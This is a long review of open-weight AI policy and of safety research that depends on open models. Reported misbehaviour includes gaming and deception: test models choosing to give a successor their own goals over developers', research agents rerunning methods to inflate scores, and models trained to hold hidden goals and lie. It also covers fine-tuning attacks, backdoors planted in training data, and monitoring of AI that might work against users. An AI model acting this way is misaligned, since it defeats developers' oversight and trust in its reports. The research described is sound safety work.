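Here dᵢ is the position laboratory i would be in if nobody published anything. aᵢ is 1 if the laboratory opens its model and 0 if it doesn't, and δᵢ is what it gains from opening, for example when outsiders fix bugs or good researchers want to work there. Δⱼᵢ is what it gains if another laboratory j opens, and the sum is over all its competitors. Each laboratory wants to maximise its own position minus that of its best competitor.

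Suppose a leader is at position 10 and a follower is at 6. If the leader opens its model, it gains 1 and the follower gains 2. If the follower opens its model, it gains 1 and the leader gains 0.5. Each can open its model or keep it closed, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Leader | Follower | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
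| closed | open | 10.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| open | closed | 11 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| open | open | 11.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 20.5 |

The leader stays closed because opening would shrink its lead by 1 unit, whatever the follower does. The follower opens because doing so always brings it half a unit closer. In this example, openness makes AI slightly better by raising the frontier from 10 to 10.5, but it makes a pause slightly harder by narrowing the gap from 4 to 3.5. If laboratories normally advance one unit a month, the leader could now pause for three and a half months instead of four.

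This matches what companies do. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their best models, while Meta published a strong model only once it had a better one to keep private. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) makes the same point without mathematics. It says companies release weights because investors have put too much money into AI, regulation is lax, openness brings prestige, and OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of everyone else. It also argues that a Chinese company probably wouldn't release a model that beat Claude and GPT. If that's right, open models may stop getting closer to the frontier once their developers reach it.

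The paper also contains a mistake that matters for policy. Mladenovic and colleagues claim that the laboratories' choices lead to the most total progress if each one opens exactly when it gains at least as much as its best competitor does. The example above meets this condition, since the leader stays closed and the follower opens, but total progress is 17.5 and would be 20.5 if both opened. The condition treats a competitor's gain as a loss, as a laboratory in a race would, but that gain is part of total progress. As long as openness harms nobody in the model, total progress is always highest when everyone opens.

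The model also cannot be used to determine whether openness slows AI down, because it fixes each laboratory's own effort in advance, as part of dᵢ, and openness can only add to it. The equations leave out the possibility that a laboratory cuts its research budget because free models have taken its customers. The model is more useful for explaining which laboratories choose openness than for predicting how fast frontier AI advances.

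### Whom a restriction delays

People who want to restrict open weights often hope to gain time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks whose access the restrictions would delay. His model starts after a laboratory has built an AI system that can do both good and harm. Skilled attackers, such as government agencies and organised criminals, can steal, distil or buy an adequate substitute. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, also want a substitute but usually have fewer ways to get one.

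Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per year of finding a substitute. If a group finds one at rate λ, the probability that it still has nothing after t years is

e^(−λt)

and that is also how much a public release would improve its chances of having the capability by then. He sets λ at 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. Publishing the weights at the start would therefore have added 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. Unskilled attackers are different. They have hardly any other way to get such a model, so a release gives them almost the whole benefit.

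Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model behind controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing it with safeguards that users can remove, and publishing it with few safeguards. He tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with removable safeguards was best in 44% of them, defenders first in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages are weak evidence of how likely each policy is to be best in reality, because they depend on the ranges he chose. Controlled access was best in 32% of cases with wider ranges and in 8% with narrower ones.

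His inputs are illustrative, and his model does not estimate how soon anyone will build a better system. But his main point also applies to a pause. The developers most able to overtake a paused leader have the most alternatives to open weights, so a ban on publishing weights would hold back a university or a small company much more than Alibaba, which can distil American models and train its own.

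His model also helps to judge the lag as a warning period. Alexander argues that if closed AI is under control and open AI turns out to be dangerous, the closed systems will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders put a model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

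where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy it, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. With his value of 2.5 for μ, defenders take about five months on average. A head start of six months then works about 60% of the time. If defenders are slow and attackers quick (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), even a full year works only 11% of the time.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that if this head start disappears, developers should have to wait before publishing their models' weights, so that people can first use the models to strengthen their defences. This rule would delay the spread of a capability without limiting anyone's training. The post favours a lag of a year or two between open models and the frontier, which is longer than any recent estimate of the actual lag.

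### Can the frontier slow down while weights stay open?

Danielms wants frontier development to stop and says this doesn't require banning open weights. Open models can't yet work well enough or long enough on their own to start improving AI, and the companies outside the frontier that might use them lack the chips for the research and training this would take. Danielms works for a company that serves open models and says so at the top of the post, but Alexander, who has no such interest, takes the same view.

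This is convincing for a short pause. A ban on publishing wouldn't stop Moonshot from training its next model, since the company could keep the weights private and sell access. Someone else's training run would end a pause, whether or not the result is public. Amodei makes the same point in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the United States has, and he thinks it makes no difference whether that government publishes the weights.

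The case for restricting the release of weights gets stronger as a pause gets longer. After about seven months at their usual speed, the followers would reach the level where the leaders had stopped. If one of them then published its weights, every company with enough chips could start from the frontier, including companies in countries that had not agreed to the pause. Many more developers would have to hold back, which is Bostrom's worry about the number of teams near the front. Restricting weights would help at that point, though less than restricting training, which would also help earlier.

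Published research could also weaken a limit on computing power. Many plans to slow AI would cap the number of calculations that a company may use to train a model, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. At the fourfold yearly improvement that Amodei estimated in early 2025, a company that stayed at the cap for two years could then train a model that would have taken 16 times as many calculations at the start.

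Anthropic has proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and also have very large AI revenues or research budgets. It too expects dangerous models to take less computing power over time, so it wants a review of the thresholds at least once a year and eventually a switch to measures of capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

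IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap on computing power. IFP says a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth about 13 months, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If computing power stopped growing and efficiency kept improving fourfold each year, or two doublings, each year would bring about six and a half months of ordinary progress. With a threefold gain, it would bring about five. A cap might therefore halve the pace of AI progress.

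The true figure could be higher or lower. Amodei made his estimate before AI did much of the research at the leading companies, and AI may since have sped up the search for better methods. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a strict cap could slow that search. When a company finds more efficient methods, the cap becomes less effective for that company alone if it keeps them secret, and for everyone if it publishes them.

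This is a stronger reason to restrict research papers than to restrict weights, which don't reveal how a developer trained a model so cheaply. A government that wanted to slow the frontier for several years might therefore want to block the publication of new training methods, even if it left existing open models alone. Such a restriction would seriously harm open science, and it would be hard to enforce because the same discovery may help someone train a larger model or run a small one on a laptop.

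The same arithmetic is somewhat reassuring for people who worry that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. If American companies gave up half their computing power, the advantage it gives them would fall from about 13 months to about 10. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would eliminate a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues against exempting open weights from all rules for a different reason. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he says that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks if it also lets people publish any model they like, regardless of what the government decides. This seems right, but it is an argument about dangerous models rather than the pace of progress. A government could block the release of a dangerous model while frontier development continued at full speed.

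### What the plans for a slowdown say about openness

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but more slowly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety work.

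A year or two is longer than the lead Amodei says American companies usually have. In a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will overtake them. He therefore wants to make that lead as large as possible through tighter controls on chips and a ban on unauthorised distillation.

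Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that the United States will always want a larger lead before it slows down, and that one way to get it is to develop its own AI faster. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes the same tension and compares the essay with a mathematical model of a two-player race. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. That outcome disappears when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips.

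The essay doesn't mention open models, as Xataka and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* point out. Xataka argues that the plan would still hurt them. If a sufficiently capable model needs a safety certificate, a closed company can vouch for every copy because it runs them all. An open developer can't, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Xataka adds that the weights of Qwen and DeepSeek are already on computers worldwide, so the rules might mostly hold back open developers in America and Europe.

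How badly open developers would be hurt depends on what the certificate covers. If it requires that nobody can ever make the model dangerous, developers could not openly release the weights of any model with dangerous abilities. If it requires developers to test the model before training or using its successor, it would treat open and closed developers much more alike.

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, mainly describes the latter kind of rule. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), its proposals include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models, except for safety work. These rules would apply before a company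 decided whether to publish a model's weights. But the government could also block models that failed a safety test, and that power would matter most to open developers.

A 90-day wait is less than half of Epoch's average lag, and older models could still help with research in the meantime. But the waits would add up over several generations of models if Chinese companies didn't wait too. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

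The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go much further. Its 2025 draft of an international agreement describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. With China inside the agreement, the size of the American lead would matter much less. The training limits would apply whether or not a company publishes its weights. The research ban would affect open science most, because publishing a paper on more efficient training would be illegal even for researchers who never released a model.

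## What open models and open data let safety researchers learn

A ban on publishing training research would also affect people who are trying to make AI safe, because they too need to know how training shapes a model. Supporters of open science reason roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to train a very capable model so that it reliably behaves well.
2. To find out, researchers have to experiment on training itself, for example by changing the training data while keeping everything else the same.
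3. These experiments require training data, training code and checkpoints, as well as finished models.
4. For the best models, only a few people inside closed companies have all of these.
5. If developers published them, more people could work on safe training and check each other's results, so the world would learn how to do it sooner.

A critic can accept the first four steps and still doubt the conclusion. The few safety researchers inside closed companies may be enough to do the work, since they have the best models and plenty of chips. Researchers may also learn little about large models from experiments on small open ones.

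### Why EleutherAI and Lambert build open models

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. When others worried that this was unsafe, the group argued in a blog post that some important safety research is possible only with a large trained model. Researchers need a model's weights to look inside it, and some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, become noticeable only in large models. The group also took seriously the possibility that the first AI to transform the world would be a scaled-up transformer with no radically new design idea. If so, people could learn about dangerous systems in advance by studying weaker ones of the same kind.

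They thought releasing the copy would do little extra harm because GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused a catastrophe. In their view, OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing its paper, which showed every well-funded group that such a model was possible and fairly simple to build.

This reasoning applies only to models that resemble ones people already have. EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. A model that large would be nearly 6,000 times the size of GPT-3, while Kimi K3 is only about 16 times the size of GPT-3. But size is a poor guide to danger, because today's models are also much more capable than older models of the same size. The argument is stronger for releasing models some way behind the frontier than for releasing a new frontier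 model.

The view that open weights help safety research has since become fairly standard, and it appears in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). EleutherAI is now a non-profit institute with 15 staff, and one of its stated aims is to keep the study of large models from being limited to a few companies.

The group also did much of its research in public chat rooms. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that the informal setting made people more willing to share negative results. They accept that some findings should stay private, and that a group working this way can't check every conversation for dangerous information.

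In *Why I build open language models*, published in Interconnects in October 2024, Lambert writes that the Allen Institute is trying to accelerate the science of language models. He wants to speed up public understanding of AI so that academics, regulators and everyone else can keep up with the companies commercialising the models. He thinks of the Olmo models mainly as research infrastructure, and the institute documents every step so that other groups can pursue ideas it had no time for.

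Lambert also thought that open work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, was up to several years behind closed work. That supports the fourth step of the argument, because the method is one of the main ways to make models behave well.

One reader of Interconnects, who had used Olmo's checkpoints for research, pointed out in a comment that once Llama's weights are public, releasing Olmo as well makes little difference to people who want to misuse AI but an enormous difference to researchers. This is a good argument for publishing the data and checkpoints of models weaker than existing open ones, but it doesn't help justify the first release of a more capable model.

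### What each level of access allows

Researchers can answer different questions depending on what a developer gives them.

| Access | What researchers can do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Send text and read the answers | How the model behaves |
| Weights | Examine its internal calculations and fine-tune it | What happens inside it, and how further training changes it |
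| Checkpoints | Compare the model at different stages of training | When a behaviour appeared |
| Data and training code | Change the data or the method and train again | What caused the behaviour |

Researchers can show that a closed model is capable of a behavior using only a paid interface. If the model deceives a user in a test, the company and the public may need to know, whatever the cause. But *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems with drawing more general conclusions from such tests.

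Companies change their models and withdraw old ones. Between March and June 2023, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at judging whether a number is prime changed by up to 60%. OpenAI has since retired both of the GPT-3.5 versions in that comparison, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

Another problem is that a commercial product usually contains more than a language model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the product refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model learned to refuse or a separate filter blocked the request.

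The interface also hides most of the model's predictions. Suppose someone forgets a pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something to replace it. To test whether a model's predictions reflect what is physically possible, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water". Its output alone may not show this, because the model may write some other word. Asking it to choose between the two is a different test, because that also measures how well it answers questions.

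Companies could remove some of the obstacles to research on closed models by keeping old versions available and offering the models without the extra components. They could also give selected researchers deeper access without publishing the weights. Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models suit some research, such as finding a mathematical proof that anyone can check or studying how a popular product affects its users.

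Researchers do much more with a model's weights than with an interface. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) found 258 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights. Researchers fine-tuned a model in 67% of them and examined its internals in 27%. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send text and study the answers. These percentages don't measure what share of safety research depends on weights, because the sample covers all kinds of research on language models and Miller and colleagues selected the 258 papers because they needed weights.

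Open models let safety researchers make changes they could not make through a chat window. In one study in the sample, researchers changed individual layers of a model and found that even a small edit to one layer could produce harmful answers about biotechnology and finance.

Researchers need a model's pretraining data to trace a behaviour to its source. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. None of the eight model families that Miller and colleagues examined had public pretraining data. The Pythia models come with saved copies from different points in training (checkpoints) and a record of the order of their training data, so researchers can look at what a model had been trained on by the time a behaviour appeared. To establish that particular text caused the behaviour, they still have to train another model without it.

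### Training the same model on different data

Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals, because developers often add them after the model has learned the dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never been trained on that information would be harder to make dangerous. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

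The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using the same design as Pythia and 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each model. For the filtered models, a program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strict version of the filter removed all flagged documents, while a milder version used a small language model to identify harmless ones to keep in the last part of training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

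The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

But the team tested factual knowledge related to biological threats, which isn't the same as the ability to help someone make a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a second defence that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, reduced this problem. But no defence stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

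The paper also reports a failed attempt to make the models even more ignorant. The team had an AI model rewrite a separate collection of biology papers to contain false information, and added the results to the last part of training. This gave no clear benefit and often increased the models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. Other groups can now avoid repeating the attempt.

This experiment needed public training data and training code. The weights of a finished model would not have been enough, because the experiment tested what happens when a model is trained on different data from the start. A large closed company could easily have run it alone, but a company that keeps its weights private has less reason to, because its customers can't freely retrain the model.

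Some companies were already filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they judged the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI used some safeguards of this general kind in the open models it released in August 2025. *Deep Ignorance* came out the same month, so OpenAI probably didn't get the idea from it. *Deep Ignorance* contributed a detailed result that outsiders could check and models they could use. It's still uncertain how well such safeguards work against real attackers.

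Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) soon used one of those models in *Alignment Pretraining* to study more broadly whether models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, including much of the writing on AI safety. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining.

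Tice and colleagues compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data differed mainly in what it contained about AI. For two of them, the researchers added millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

Each question in the test gave the model a choice between two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or the model's own goals. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

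| Training text about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The artificial documents covered situations like those in the article questions, so a model might have learned only what to do in those cases. But the last model's bad choices also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, for which the researchers wrote no documents. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

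The effect persisted after some post-training. The team trained all four models further on Olmo 3's public data and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Training on the text about well-behaved AI also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

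The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later.

The experiment tested small models on questions with two options, so it can't show how a capable agent would act over several days. It also left out the heavy reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. Manifund's *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a research proposal, cites two later studies from 2026. One found that the effect depends on when the model is trained on the documents, and the other found that the effect can fade with further training.

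The project depended on open science. A full training run took about 20,000 hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, or a month on 28 of them. The team started the ordinary model from the unfiltered checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had published, which saved most of a run. The same checkpoint let them test the effect of adding the documents only near the end of training, without starting again. They write in the acknowledgements that the paper would not exist without open work by EleutherAI, the Allen Institute and others.

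A leading company could have paid for all this with a tiny part of its computing budget, but Tice and colleagues describe their study as the first controlled study of the question. Companies may have run similar tests privately, which would have helped only those companies.

### Experiments on existing models

Training a model from scratch is too slow for many questions. Safety researchers often want to know what a model would do if it had a particular belief or a hidden goal. To create such a model, they write many documents that describe the belief or goal as real and train a model on them. Ideally, they would train on these documents before post-training, but then they would have to repeat post-training every time they changed the documents. Most researchers train the finished model instead, which can damage it.

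Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a cheaper method that they call grafting. They train the base model, the version that exists before post-training, on the documents. Then they add the resulting change to the finished model:

new weights = F + (B′ − B)

where F is the finished model's weights, B is the base model's, and B′ is the base model's after reading the documents. The finished model gets the new belief without going through the training that would damage it.

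They tried both methods on four artificial habits, such as the model promoting itself to users. One measure of damage is whether the model can still tell real things from made-up ones when they are unrelated to the habit. For this measure, the table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the probability the model assigns to real things being real and the probability it assigns to made-up ones being real. The table also gives a score out of 100 for how strongly the model shows the habit.

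| Model | Method | Real minus made-up | Strength of the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | no new training | 87 | 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | training the finished model | 31 | 61 |
| Qwen3-14B | grafting | 70 | 54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no new training | 78 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | training the finished model | 23 | 75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | grafting | 66 | 43 |

Grafting avoided about 70% to 80% of the damage on this measure. Qwen originally gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, which rose to 55% with the usual method and 25% with grafting. This matters because a researcher who gives a model a hidden goal and then catches it lying needs to know that the goal caused the lie, which is hard to establish if the training also changed unrelated beliefs, such as whether wizards exist.

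But grafting sometimes produces a weaker habit than the usual method does. For Llama, it achieved only about a third of the usual method's increase, though further training to conceal the habit closed most of that gap. Grafting also preserved more of the model's consistency on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, but the team tried only one habit there.

For most of this work, Nutter and colleagues needed weights from both before and after post-training, so they could not have used a model whose developer published only the finished version. They also needed Olmo 3's checkpoints from several points in post-training to find out which stage mattered. Only changes learned before any post-training avoided most of the damage, and the researchers could then add the same change at every later stage. A closed company could do this alone with its own models' checkpoints, but outsiders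 could do it only because several developers had published theirs.

In the last experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for better safety training. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic, a closed company, or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They tried to improve small models with public weights from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute.

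The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the others' results, propose a method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score. For each test, the score was

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

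The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. If a method closed half the gap on two tests but did nothing on a third, its overall score was zero. This discouraged them from raising their score on one test at the expense of the others. They also weren't allowed to copy answers from stronger models or train on test questions.

For all ten problems, the leading method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods per problem and learned from each score, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues caught cheating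 in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

In a smaller test, on flattery, the agents closed 23% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17% when they couldn't. In a separate comparison, taking away their survey of published research reduced the figure from 29% to 21%. Sharing seems to help AI researchers as it helps human ones, though the team ran each condition only once.

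The main experiment needed only open weights. The researchers also repeated it on an early, unreleased checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which is direct evidence that a closed company could have done the work alone. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run that part. With the small open models, the team could start cheaply, and other people can repeat the main experiment using the published code.

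### How much safety research uses open models

A large closed company could have run any of these four experiments, so openness wasn't necessary for someone to learn the results. The case for openness depends more on how many people do safety research outside those companies and how much of their work needs open models.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, uses a dataset of 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025, which an AI model classified. The table first covers those with enough information about the models they used, then the most cited of them.

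| Models used | All 330 papers | 93 highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both open and closed | 64% | 72% |
| Open only | 26% | 13% |
| Closed only, through an interface | 8% | 12% |
| Closed only, inside a company | 2% | 3% |

Ninety percent of the papers used at least one open model, as did 85% of the highly cited ones, so open models are clearly a normal part of safety research. But many researchers may have only prompted these models and compared their answers with a closed model's, which doesn't require access to the weights. The figures also don't separate models with only open weights from fully open models, so they are much stronger evidence that safety researchers use open weights than that they need training data and checkpoints.

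In the same dataset, only 13 of the 477 papers that the AI model could rate, or 2.7%, required frontier abilities or access for their main result. This is some evidence against the objection that small models teach us little. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research has to involve frontier systems, and gave this as a major reason the company exists. Among highly cited papers, the share that required frontier abilities or access was 7.3%. By research area, it was highest, at 8.9%, in work on monitoring and controlling AI systems that might work against their users, which makes sense because a weak model can't seriously test such controls. In research on models' internal workings, about 87% of papers needed no frontier model and gained little from stronger ones.

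These ratings are rough. The AI model's ratings matched a person's on only five of ten papers, although none of the disagreements involved the frontier category. Results from weak models also may not hold for strong ones. Filtering may work for a model with 6.9 billion parameters but fail for one with trillions, which might infer the missing information from what remains. Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models help somewhat, but even those models were far smaller than frontier models.

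Most published safety research seems to come from outside the leading companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers about 2,300 safety papers. People from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of them, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth. In the LessWrong dataset, which draws on selective yearly reviews of the field, people from frontier companies contributed to 36% of all papers and 52% of the highly cited ones. Neither count includes the companies' unpublished research, which probably contains most of the work on unreleased frontier models.

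## Whether open science helps safety more than capability

Safety researchers use open models, but so do people who want to make AI more capable. Someone can accept the whole case for open safety research and still oppose open science if they think openness helps capability research more.

### Differential progress

In 2002 Bostrom proposed trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the passage and shows how hard the idea can be to apply. For AI, differential progress means advancing safety knowledge faster than capabilities.

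Suppose dangerously capable AI is five years away, and that at the current rate researchers will have done 80% of the necessary safety work by then. The table shows how different releases would change this.

| Effect of the release | Years until dangerous AI | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 5.0 | 80% |
| Capability 10% faster, safety 30% faster | 4.5 | 95% |
| Both 25% faster | 4.0 | 80% |
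| Capability 25% faster, safety 10% faster | 4.0 | 70% |

If c is the proportional speedup in capability research and s is the speedup in safety research, the share of safety work done in time is

80% × (1 + s) / (1 + c)

A release can speed up both safety and capability research, and leave the world better or worse prepared depending on which speeds up by the larger percentage. If both speed up equally, safety research is just as far along when dangerous AI arrives, but the world is less prepared in other ways because, as Bostrom points out, institutions and international coordination also need time to improve.

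### Why safety might gain more

Safety research is a small field, so a little extra work increases it by a large percentage. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in a post on LessWrong, searched for papers from 2021 and found 533 with keywords related to AI safety, compared with 35,000 to 47,000 on AI and machine learning. If a release led to 100 extra papers and only five were about safety, the number of safety papers would grow by 0.9% and the number of other papers by at most 0.3%. A small field may also have more easy problems left.

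Counting papers is a crude measure of progress, though, since one method like R1's can matter more than a thousand ordinary papers. Safety research may also make up a larger share of the field now than it did in 2021.

Bostrom suggested that outsiders might be particularly useful for safety. Developers get objective feedback about what their AI can do, but they can more easily fool themselves about how safe it is, so a second opinion on safety is worth more. Safety also benefits everyone, so people without a product to sell have relatively more reason to work on it. But he admitted in a footnote that volunteers might prefer capability work because it is more fun or a better way to show off their skills.

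Another argument is that published weights help safety researchers more than capability researchers. The weights are a finished model, and much safety research involves testing whether a finished model has some property, such as a hidden goal. Capability researchers are trying to find out how to train a better model.

The argument is much weaker for fully open models, whose developers also publish the training recipe, because capability and safety researchers both benefit. Capability researchers can use Olmo 3's data, code and figures on training speed. Safety researchers sometimes train models too. The *Deep Ignorance* team, for example, trained models on filtered data to see whether they would be harder to misuse.

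Safety may still gain more than capability from such releases, because fully open models are far behind the frontier. A safety researcher can discover something new with a model of 7 billion parameters, but a leading company usually has better training recipes already. Similarly, Cottier estimated in *Publication decisions for large language models* that publishing GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months, but saved Meta, which had more engineers with more experience, only about two weeks.

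DeepSeek's paper on R1 described a new recipe from near the frontier. It prompted a great deal of research, mainly about capability, and the leading companies could use it too. So how new a recipe is probably matters more than how completely the developer documents it.

Published recipes are also of limited use for checking finished models. With open-source software, users can often rebuild a program from its code and confirm that they get the same program. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that this doesn't work for current frontier models, because training twice on the same data produces different weights and few organisations could afford to repeat the training. Users therefore can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data. A malicious developer could also hide a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, in a few training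 documents that nobody is likely to notice.

This is a good reason not to trust a model just because it is fully open, but it doesn't undermine experiments like *Deep Ignorance*. To find out whether filtering works, researchers need to train models with and without the filter and compare them, which doesn't require reproducing anyone's exact weights.

### Why safety might gain less

Bostrom expected safety research to be fairly open whatever happened to the rest of the field. Suppose researchers already publish 80% of their safety findings but only 40% of their capability findings. If they started publishing everything, capability research would gain far more, because public safety findings would grow by 25% and public capability findings by 150%.

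Some evidence supports his premise. Researchers with ties to Anthropic published their work on automated safety research, including code that others can run on open models. But companies don't publish all their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't find a company that had explained precisely how it filtered dangerous material out of its training data.

Bostrom's argument also applies much better to findings than to research materials. A safety researcher may be willing to publish everything and still have no suitable model to study. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that insufficient access to large models, and to information about how companies had trained them, often limited safety research. Releasing models would solve that problem in a way that sharing papers more freely wouldn't.

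Findings from small models also may not hold at the frontier. Seger and colleagues note that some abilities appear only in the largest models, and that smaller ones don't reliably show them even after training on a larger model's answers. Only 2.7% of the safety papers in the LessWrong dataset needed frontier abilities or access for their main result. That is reassuring, but it may partly reflect which questions outsiders are able to study. The risk that findings won't carry over is greatest for experiments on training itself, because they rely on fully open models, which are much smaller than the best open-weight ones.

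Capability research has the same problem, since a training trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. But a leading company has an obvious commercial reason to try a promising trick, and it may have less reason to try a safety method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes limited incentives for private companies to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. Still, closed companies frequently adopt techniques and safety practices developed with open-weight models, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

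Some safety research also makes AI more capable. For instance, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Open research on this technique therefore helps both safety and capability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety scores follow general ability. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability and combined the results into one capability score, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed:

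ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

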